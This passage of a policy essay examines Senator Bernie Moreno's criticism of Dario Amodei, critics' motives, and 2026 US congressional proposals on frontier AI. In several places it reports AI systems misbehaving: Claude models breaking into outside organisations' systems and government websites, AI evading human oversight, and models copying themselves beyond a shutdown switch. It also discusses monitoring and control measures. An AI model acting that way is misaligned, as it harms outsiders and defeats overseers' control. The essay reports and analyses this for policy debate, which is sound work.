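China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warning "fearmongering" on September 14, three weeks before Moreno called his commentary "panic-inducing". Beijing objected to what Amodei wrote about China, while Moreno objected to what he said about AI.

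Alex Shultz, who writes about the technology industry, thought Amodei was making conflict more likely. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused him of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it, and noted that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". The objection points to a real tension in Amodei's plan to hold China back and then have it join an agreement, since China has little reason to sign one that fixes it in second place. Amodei could answer that governments often negotiate more seriously with a rival they can't beat, and that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while remaining enemies.

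Those agreements depended on counting missiles, which satellites could see. Inspectors could count chips and measure the electricity large data centers use, which would make a very large training run hard to hide. They would find it much harder to detect a better training method, which may let a company do more with the chips it already has. Distillation raises a similar problem for export controls, because copying a model takes fewer chips than inventing one. The controls also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips and give smugglers a reason to supply foreign ones.

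Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls on China, which would hold back companies that sell cheaper models. That is a reason to check Amodei's claims about China as carefully as his claims about extinction, though it doesn't make him wrong.

The US government has not always prioritized its lead over China either. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip, which was much more powerful than the chips earlier rules permitted. The following month Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Selling those chips probably threatened the American lead more than anything Amodei said on CNN.

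## Where does Moreno stand among critics of Amodei and of the technology industry?

Moreno has opposed some of the technology industry's interests and supported others. A month before he wrote to Amodei, he threatened to tax away the subsidies that states give to data centers, where companies train and run AI. Before the letter, his complaints about AI were mostly about tax breaks and electricity bills rather than how AI models behave.

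### Moreno's record on technology

On September 3, at an energy conference in Columbus, Moreno said he planned to propose a federal tax equal to 100 percent of any tax incentive that a state or local government gives a data center. States could still offer the incentives, but companies would gain nothing from them, as Staver (2026) explained in *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*. For example, if Ohio excused a company from $5 million of sales tax, the company would owe the federal government $5 million instead.

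Moreno had attacked one of these deals in March. Ohio had given Ark Data Centers a $4.5 million tax break for an expansion that the state expected to create 10 full-time jobs, or $450,000 per job. He complained to the state agency that approved the deal, and his office announced a second letter to the Carlyle Group, the investment firm behind the project.

At the conference he also objected to how companies and officials had presented data centers to the public. According to States Newsroom's *Ohio US Senator calls to end data center subsidies* (2026), he said people had heard that the centers would take their water, raise their electricity prices and eventually put them out of work, all with help from their taxes. He called this "the worst sales pitch in the history of sales pitches" and thought people should have heard about the competition with China and AI's benefits for research. He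 spoke five days before Coxon resigned, so he already believed the industry was describing AI badly, and his letter applied the same complaint to Amodei's warnings.

Data centers were also hurting his party in Ohio. Jon Husted, the state's other Republican senator, was defending his seat against Sherrod Brown, whom Moreno had beaten in 2024. In August the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Husted's office would not say whether he supported Moreno's tax. Republican senators have since elected Moreno to chair the committee for the 2028 elections, according to his Senate home page, *U.S. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio*.

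On November 19 the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill on permits for energy and infrastructure projects, sending it to the House. Edwards (2026) reports in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that the bill would direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Martin Heinrich, a Democratic sponsor, said data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy.

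Moreno praised the vote four days later in a post on X, which VoteWiser's *Bernie Moreno* reproduces from a Benzinga report. He named four Democrats who had voted no and wrote that they "sided with Silicon Valley over your electric bill", probably because they wanted campaign contributions. He gave no evidence of this in the post. Catherine Cortez Masto, one of the four, had said she opposed the bill because it would undermine the sovereignty of Native American tribes. A senator could also vote against the bill without siding with Silicon Valley, since one environmental campaigner had called it "a massive giveaway to the data center industry".

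Moreno's position on electricity costs is popular. In September the House voted 417 to 3 to pass a separate bill that would make data centers pay for grid upgrades, as Hale (2026) reported in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*. Moreno's 100 percent tax would go much further.

Moreno has also voted on AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the ban, so Moreno voted to remove it. This put him on the same side as Amodei, who had called the ban "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. But such a lopsided vote is weak evidence of any one senator's views, since even Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it.

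Moreno does not seem to have written an AI bill. VoteWiser's *Bernie Moreno OH Republican Senator* lists 18 bills and resolutions that he sponsored between October 2025 and November 2026. None of the titles mentions AI or data centers, though one of the bills may still contain a provision on AI. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

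Moreno has done more on other technologies. He and the Democrat Ruben Gallego introduced a bill against scam advertisements on social media, and Moreno's office quoted him attacking social media companies for "business models that knowingly enable scams". He has been friendlier to cryptocurrency. *Senator Moreno's Legislation*, a list from his office, includes a bill to promote blockchains, the shared digital ledgers that cryptocurrencies run on. LegiPlex's *Bernie Moreno 2025-2026 Regular Session* lists him as a co-sponsor of the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar.

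Federal Election Commission filings show that Defend American Jobs, a political committee funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors, spent about $40 million to help elect Moreno in 2024. The largest donors to its parent network were the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in both cryptocurrency and AI. The law barred the committee from coordinating this spending with Moreno's campaign. He had founded a blockchain company before he first ran for the Senate, so his interest in the technology came before the committee's support. The filings don't show why he holds his positions on cryptocurrency or Amodei.

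### Other critics suspect a plan

Many of Amodei's critics think he warns about AI because the warnings help Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they govern. If a law required every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on audits, for example, Anthropic could easily pay, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue could not. The start-up would close or sell itself to a larger company, and Anthropic would have one fewer competitor.

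Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small companies, and Amodei's proposals apply to frontier companies. But an exemption wouldn't help a smaller company that tried to build a frontier model, so Sacks's worry partly applies even to a well-designed law.

Other skeptics think the warnings are advertising for a powerful product. Some Republicans in Congress told Raw Story in September that the warnings were a money grab.

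Critics on the left also suspect financial motives, but they tend to focus on the share sale. In September, National Memo's *No Brakes! Anthropic Speeding Toward IPO As The World Awaits AI Disaster* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's postponed IPO with Anthropic's apparent rush to list, and said the news about malfunctioning AI made it easy to see why Anthropic was hurrying. On this view, Anthropic wanted to sell its shares before bad news lowered their price. The day after the listing, Heffernan (2026) argued in *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* that excitement over the company's valuation hid an industry in trouble.

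Press accounts of Moreno's letter show him making only some of these charges:

| Charge | Who makes it | Does Moreno make it? |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings frighten people and leave out what AI can do for them | Moreno | Yes |
| It is inconsistent to warn of extinction while selling shares | Moreno | Yes |
| Talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns | Moreno and some critics on the left | Yes, though the left worries more about neglected harms |
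| The warnings are meant to win rules that hurt competitors | Sacks | No |
| The warnings are meant to make money | Some Republicans in Congress | No |
| The danger is real, so companies should stop | Sanders | No |

Moreno probably left out the money motive because it does not fit his argument. He was not being polite, given what he wrote about the four Democrats in November. He thinks the warnings contradict the share sale and undermine it, while critics who suspect a money grab think the warnings are advertising that helps to sell the shares. A critic could combine the two views by saying that the warnings attract investors and frighten everyone else, but Moreno's complaint was about the investors too.

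### How good is the reply about motive?

Ten days after Moreno's letter, the blogger Scott Alexander answered the theories about money and regulatory capture in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argued that experts with no stake in AI companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

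His evidence about Amodei goes back to 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry. That October, Amodei took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the risk from superintelligence. The record of it is 62 pages long. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI companies might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO.

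This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell shares, because he would have had to start 13 years before the IPO and 8 years before Anthropic existed. Hedley's plan also resembles the one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so Amodei was interested in slowing the race long before he was in the lead.

It is weaker evidence that money doesn't influence him now. A person can sincerely hold a belief for years and still be more willing to act on the parts of it that make money. Amodei believes that AI is dangerous and that a careful company should build it, and the second belief has made him extremely rich. If self-interest has distorted his thinking, it has probably affected his view of what to do about AI more than his fear of it.

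Alexander's point about unaffiliated experts concerns whether Amodei's warning is reasonable. If many academics with no shares in Anthropic think AI might cause human extinction, as surveys suggest, then the warning is more likely to be reasonable, though Amodei could still have selfish reasons for giving it. To anyone deciding whether to worry, the academics' opinions matter more than his motives, because those opinions would be the same even if he were warning people only to raise the share price.

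Some of these experts are also less independent than others. Alexander says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, was affiliated with a major AI company, but he also says that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Leaving is still good evidence of sincerity, because it usually costs money. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked losing $2 million of OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Paul Christiano worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, and they probably influenced each other, so their agreement counts for less than two strangers' would. The views of the academics in the surveys are the most useful on this point. Self-interest can also be a reason to dismiss the danger, and Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

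The charge of regulatory capture could be true even if Amodei is completely sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays drew support from Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and from bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and wanted the legal shops closed. Anthropic may honestly believe that frontier AI needs strict rules and also benefit from rules that its smaller competitors can't afford. Whether the charge is right depends on what a proposed law would require, whom it would exempt, and whether Anthropic would support a version that lost it customers, so evidence of what Amodei believed in 2013 can't settle it.

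Share prices so far provide little evidence for or against regulatory capture. Anthropic's stock rose sharply on November 30, the day Amodei shared an essay calling for federal AI rules (Nitzberg, 2026, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*). The rise could mean that investors expected the rules to protect Anthropic, but it could also have many other causes, and shares often move a lot in their second week of trading. A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies on every day when Amodei gave a major warning, but Anthropic's shares have not been trading long enough for that.

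The warnings also carry risks for Anthropic, which told investors that its positions on safety could bring political retaliation. Bonifacic (2026) thought the company was right to worry about its regulatory future in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. If Anthropic wanted favorable rules from the Trump administration, it would have had easier ways to seek them than contradicting the president.

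But Alexander's defense does not help Amodei much against Moreno. If Amodei has sincerely feared superintelligence since 2013, the charge of hypocrisy becomes more serious. His sincerity also does not strengthen Anthropic's argument that others would build AI less carefully.

### Is industry money behind the backlash?

Some supporters of AI regulation make the reverse accusation, that AI industry money is behind the attacks on people like Amodei. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to help collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling the advocates a "doomer cult", linking them to the "woke left", and criticizing METR, the testing organization that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator. All nine had been around for some time but became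 much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, the White House, or political operatives working for them. He named Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups linked to the industry, and Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. He also found active accounts with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left that dismissed the warnings as hype.

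This shows that people with a financial interest in avoiding regulation were among the loudest critics, but not that they organized the others. Johnston searched for particular attacks and then studied the accounts that made them, so we can't tell from his sample how common those attacks were among people without industry ties. Thousands of people reacting separately to Coxon's post would also produce a sudden increase after September 8. Payments for posts, shared scripts or private instructions would be much better evidence of a campaign.

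Johnston is not neutral either. He founded the Midas Project, an advocacy group that presses AI companies to take safety more seriously, and he wants AI regulated. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI and deserve skepticism too. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a political group that supports AI regulation, so if industry funding were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit arguments on both sides.

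None of this evidence connects the campaign to Moreno's letter. Andreessen Horowitz helped pay for the cryptocurrency network that supported him in 2024 and funds groups opposed to AI regulation, but a shared donor is not evidence that anyone asked him to write to Amodei. His plan to tax data-center subsidies would also cost the industry money.

### Republicans who take the warnings seriously

Moreno's fellow Republicans have no single view of these warnings. In the week Coxon resigned, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote to OpenAI asking for details of the Hugging Face incident. Rozen reported for Reuters that Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted the House to hold a special session on AI, and that Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas said Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI". Senate Republican leader John Thune had been working on AI legislation for some time.

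Semafor reported that Ted Cruz was also working with Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Cruz had earlier tried to stop states from regulating AI, so his involvement suggests that a Republican can dislike most AI regulation and still want rules against the worst disasters. Many conservatives find biological and nuclear threats a more acceptable reason for a law than a machine that escapes human control, because those threats involve familiar weapons and human enemies.

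Moran went further in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, where his office described AI systems as capable of "evading human oversight, and accelerating their own development". Amodei said two similar developments had changed his mind about slowing down.

Outside Congress, Steve Bannon has taken a harder line on AI than Amodei, signing a public statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bannon distrusts the technology companies as well as AI, so he can accept Amodei's warning and still distrust him.

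Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the Republican effort to remove the ban on state AI laws, starts from a harm that parents can already see. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), her office argued that technology companies should have a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm, and pointed to children who had become addicted to social media. Her case does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence.

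Republicans' opposition to the technology industry on one issue does not predict their views on another. Hawley, who has pressed AI companies about losing control of their models, was one of only two Republicans to vote against the permitting bill that Moreno praised for making data centers pay. Moreno is tougher than most of his colleagues on data-center subsidies, but he has shown less interest than Hawley or Moran in what happens when AI models escape their developers' control.

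## What was at stake for Anthropic in Congress?

When Moreno wrote to him, Amodei wanted Congress to pass safety rules that would bind both Anthropic and its competitors. Those rules would need Republican votes to pass the Senate. Moreno was a Republican senator and sat on two committees that covered the subjects of his letter.

### Moreno's committees and the 60-vote rule

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation handles bills on technology, communications and consumer affairs. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, claimed jurisdiction over "forty percent of the economy" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress*. Those rosters put Moreno on four subcommittees, including the one for science, manufacturing and competitiveness, but not the one for consumer protection, technology and data privacy. PolicySoup's *Subcommittee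 on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* still listed him in June 2026 among seven Republicans and six Democrats, so one Republican siding with the Democrats could decide a vote.

Moreno also sat on a Banking subcommittee in March 2026, according to LegiList's *Securities, Insurance, and Investment Subcommittee*. The subcommittee oversees the SEC, which was then months away from reviewing Anthropic's share sale. He could have used a hearing to ask the SEC's chairman how a company should describe the risk of extinction to small investors. Ordinary members can also propose amendments and vote, but a committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing or a vote.

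Senators can debate most bills indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to stop. In August, Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats and allied independents held 47, according to AAHKS's *119th Congress Leadership & Key Committee Reference* (2026), a guide from an association of surgeons. If all 47 backed an AI safety bill, they would still need 13 Republicans to end debate.

By October at least five Republican senators had shown interest in an AI safety law, though not all in the same one: Cruz, Thune, Hawley, Blackburn and John Kennedy of Louisiana. To reach 13, Anthropic would probably have to persuade senators like Moreno, who accepted that frontier AI carries risks but disliked talk of slowing down. His letter suggests that Amodei was not persuading him.

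### The bills on October 5

No AI safety bill was close to becoming law that day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. The House then left for a recess until after the midterms. Speaker Mike Johnson had said Congress should "not smother American innovation".

Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were drafting the bill with the best prospects, which addressed biological and nuclear risks. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who considered it the only one with a chance before 2027. Thune's involvement mattered because, as majority leader, he schedules votes. Klobuchar described the bill's aim more broadly than Cruz did, as "commonsense guardrails" for AI systems.

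The three senators had not published a text, but Reuters reported on Senate talks that appear to be theirs. Rozen (2026) wrote in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators were discussing making companies responsible for designing safe products and involving the federal courts. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were meeting a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) added in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could stop a model's release and that the draft would override state AI laws.

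The effect on Anthropic would depend largely on what counted as reasonable care. Its models had entered other organizations' systems because a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. A regulator might decide that reasonable care includes checking for such a connection before every test, which Anthropic could do easily. A duty to prove that a model has no hidden objectives would be far more demanding, because nobody yet knows how to prove it.

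Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a Department of Energy program to assess the most powerful AI systems, and companies could not deploy such a system without taking part. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, about half a percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so losing permission to deploy would hurt the company far more than the fine. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in mid-September that the two senators were pressing for a vote and had told congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

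Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. His ban would have stopped Anthropic's central plan, which was to use AI to build better AI. It was also the proposal least likely to pass, since it would have needed at least 13 Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who rejected any slowdown.

Kennedy had an "AI kill switch" bill, and Solender describes a similar House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, which would require AI companies to build in a shutdown control that a person can activate. Anthropic could meet this requirement fairly easily in ordinary use, because it runs Claude on computers it controls or rents and had already switched off two models for every customer in June. A switch would help less if a model had copied itself to computers Anthropic could not reach. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce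 an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley bills.

The most detailed House proposal was the FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would require outside evaluators to assess frontier companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. In their June draft, they also proposed three years of preemption, during which federal law would override state laws on the same matter, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the main change for the company would have been that its competitors had to admit them too.

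Safety advocates worried that Congress would replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. On September 16 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

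### Executive Order 14409

While Congress debated, the Trump administration was already reviewing Anthropic's models before release. Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 in June, which created a "voluntary pre-release review framework for frontier models", according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) from Sen. Warner's office.

The first plan was much stricter, according to 李's summary of an October letter from Warren and Blumenthal to administration officials, which relied on press reports. In May the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, drafted a plan for a mandatory 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The two stages would have taken 135 days, a long wait given how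 small the American lead over China is.

Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, according to the senators, and the administration made the system voluntary and narrowed its scope. Zuckerberg and Musk then reportedly complained to Trump, and the testing window shrank from 90 days to 30.

Anthropic's reported objection is awkward for Amodei, who by November was asking Congress for mandatory outside testing. He says he changed his mind over the summer about slowing down, which may partly explain the difference. A company could also support mandatory tests in principle but consider this version too slow or too vague. Warren and Blumenthal were trying to show that industry lobbying had weakened the plan, and in this case Anthropic appears to have been part of that lobbying.

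The word "voluntary" is also misleading. Anthropic could decline a review, but the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the June export restrictions had already shown that the administration had other ways to hurt the company. As early as June, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) treated the government's power to shut the company down as a danger to the share sale. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats complained that the administration's standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque.

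Anthropic had a commercial reason to want a law as well as a safety reason. If a statute set clear tests and deadlines, the company and its investors would know what it had to do before releasing a model. Under the existing arrangement, Anthropic had to guess what officials would accept, and some of them disliked the company.

### What Anthropic asked for

In August, Amodei endorsed a central AI regulator modeled on FINRA, Semafor reported. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and the SEC supervises it. Sacks mocked the idea as a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long lines. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) countered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

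Anthropic had also urged lawmakers in June not to preempt state AI regulation before Congress passed rigorous federal rules, according to American Bazaar (2026). The company had helped shape California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

On October 16, eleven days after Moreno's letter, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill was weaker than many of the company's supporters expected. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects to three main features of the draft.

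Outside evaluators would have to assess companies for catastrophic risk, but nobody would license the evaluators or set standards for their work, and they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and could switch agencies.

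To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

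The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, while leaving child safety laws in place. The original FRONTIER Act did much the same, but Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft also did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. Hashim considered this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thought full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year.

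Anthropic can defend part of this. It had lost government contracts and export permission within a few months, so it had good reason to want a judge to check the administration's decisions. A future commerce secretary could block a model to punish its maker, and an appeal after the fact might come too late to save the product. But Anthropic's version would leave the model on sale while the case was argued, and the public would bear the risk of delay. Congress could avoid that risk and still guard against abuse by letting the department stop a release immediately and requiring a court to review the order within, say, ten days.

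Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment, and the dangers of automating AI research. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports a backlash against the draft for setting its threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths. That complaint was less fair, though the number sounds callous. California's SB 53 uses almost the same one, and such a threshold separates disasters that need special rules from accidents that ordinary law already covers.

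Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Amodei also replied to Calvin at length. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. But he also listed choices it had made to its own disadvantage, including supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.

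That record strongly suggests that Anthropic does not oppose all regulation. But the legal language it drafted would have protected the company from the government more carefully than it protected the public from a dangerous model. The draft is better evidence for Sacks's charge of regulatory capture than anything Amodei had said on television, although it would have shielded every frontier company without favoring Anthropic.

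### What Moreno's letter had to do with legislation

Neither Stan nor 李 mentions a bill that Moreno endorsed in the letter or threatened to support against Anthropic. Moreno's view that the country can manage frontier risks without a pause is incompatible with Sanders's ban, but compatible with the Cruz draft and possibly with the Hawley bill.

Anthropic wanted Congress to change the law, and public alarm was helping to advance the bills. Solender found that several new bipartisan efforts had begun in the week after the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, and that older proposals had gained momentum. Moreno wanted Amodei to change how he talked, but if everyone at Anthropic had started talking about cures and national security instead, lawmakers would have felt less pressure to pass the rules Amodei wanted.

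But the same warnings were annoying people whose votes Amodei needed. Curi reported on October 24 that lawmakers and White House advisers increasingly saw AI executives as a political liability. Lawmakers complained that the executives switched between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican on the Commerce Committee, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI to the public. Curi quoted Moreno's letter as another example of the irritation.

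Moreno was therefore voicing a fairly common complaint. Curi does not describe his letter as the source of that complaint, or credit him with changing a bill, a vote or Anthropic's behavior.

The administration's more concrete grievance was that Amodei had attended Trump's gathering on September 29 without disclosing that Anthropic models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and published a blog post the next evening. One official told Curi, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also developing an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI.

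Anthropic had also damaged its standing with Congress by writing to lawmakers that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later withdrew that claim. Amodei told Calvin that the company could have handled this better too. A senator deciding whether to trust Anthropic's advice on legislation should give more weight to an inaccurate account of real incidents than to a gloomy interview.

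### The midterms

House Democrats sent a letter to AI companies on October 27, the day Warren wrote to Amodei about the IPO. They were in the minority and could not force the companies to answer, but Democrats won the midterm elections a week later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect many more hearings and subpoenas once the party retakes Congress in January.

A Democratic Senate majority would affect Anthropic mainly through the committee chairs. Warren would be in line to lead the Banking Committee, and could then seek a subpoena for the financial information she had requested in a letter. Moreno would be in the minority on both of his relevant committees. He would still have his vote, and as the incoming chair of the Senate Republicans' campaign committee, he would have some influence over how the party's candidates talk about AI in 2028.

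Even with a Democratic majority, most AI bills would need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could also veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In September, he had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX."

Pressure for a law kept growing anyway. On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that top Democrats were demanding new restrictions after Axios revealed internal safety alarms at frontier AI companies.

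### Amodei's November plan

At the end of November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which turned his September proposals into a list of measures for Congress. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government would be able to block risky training. The plan also included a possible 60-to-90-day wait between model generations. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

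The plan is considerably tougher than the bill Anthropic had circulated in October. It covers models while a company is still training them. This matters because Anthropic and its competitors use new models internally before customers see them. A model could speed up AI research without ever going on sale, and a law limited to public releases would not cover it.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge has some merit for the waiting period, because the leader keeps its lead if every company has to wait equally long, and in November independent testers ranked a Claude model first. But the wait would also stop Anthropic from using its best model to pull further ahead, which is the strategy it described to investors. A company trying only to protect its position would probably not volunteer for that restriction. Terry found little enthusiasm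 for the proposals outside Anthropic.

### Three bills in December

By December 4 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, not including the Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft, according to Hashim and colleagues. None of the three had become law. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy had released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

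All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with what Anthropic had proposed in October:

| Proposal | Who would test the models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | Persuade a federal court | Mostly overridden |
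| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Block it, though without binding federal safety standards | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refuse the approval required for release | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Block its release if it seems unacceptably dangerous | Kept |

The last column shows how quickly the politics had changed. The leading Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws, and so would Anthropic's draft in October. Seven weeks later, none of the three bills would have. Incidents, public opinion and the midterms probably all contributed, and the advocates who had attacked Anthropic's version may have too.

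The MONITOR Act would change Anthropic's routine the least. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. This again suggests that "voluntary" review had come to work much like an approval process, although a license would at least come with published rules.

The SAFE AI Act would require the most of Anthropic and comes closest to what Amodei says he wants. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, the center could ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. An organization whose systems Claude had broken into could then seek compensation from Anthropic,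 even though nobody at the company had told Claude to do it.

But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Amodei's September warning about a takeover of the internet covered only the following six to twelve months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the main safeguards would take effect in July 2028, ten months after that period ended. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, so in the meantime Anthropic would remain subject to one official's judgment.

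The White House was moving faster. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI strategy, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, setting a deadline for one of the promises in the White House Accord.

The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Obernolte, who had led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, was still talking to her but had not formally joined the revised version. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

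Moreno does not appear to have backed or opposed any of these bills, or to have requested a hearing or introduced an AI bill of his own since his letter. In a December opinion article for Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim edits, Nathaniel Moran argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Moreno might find that argument easier to accept than Amodei's.
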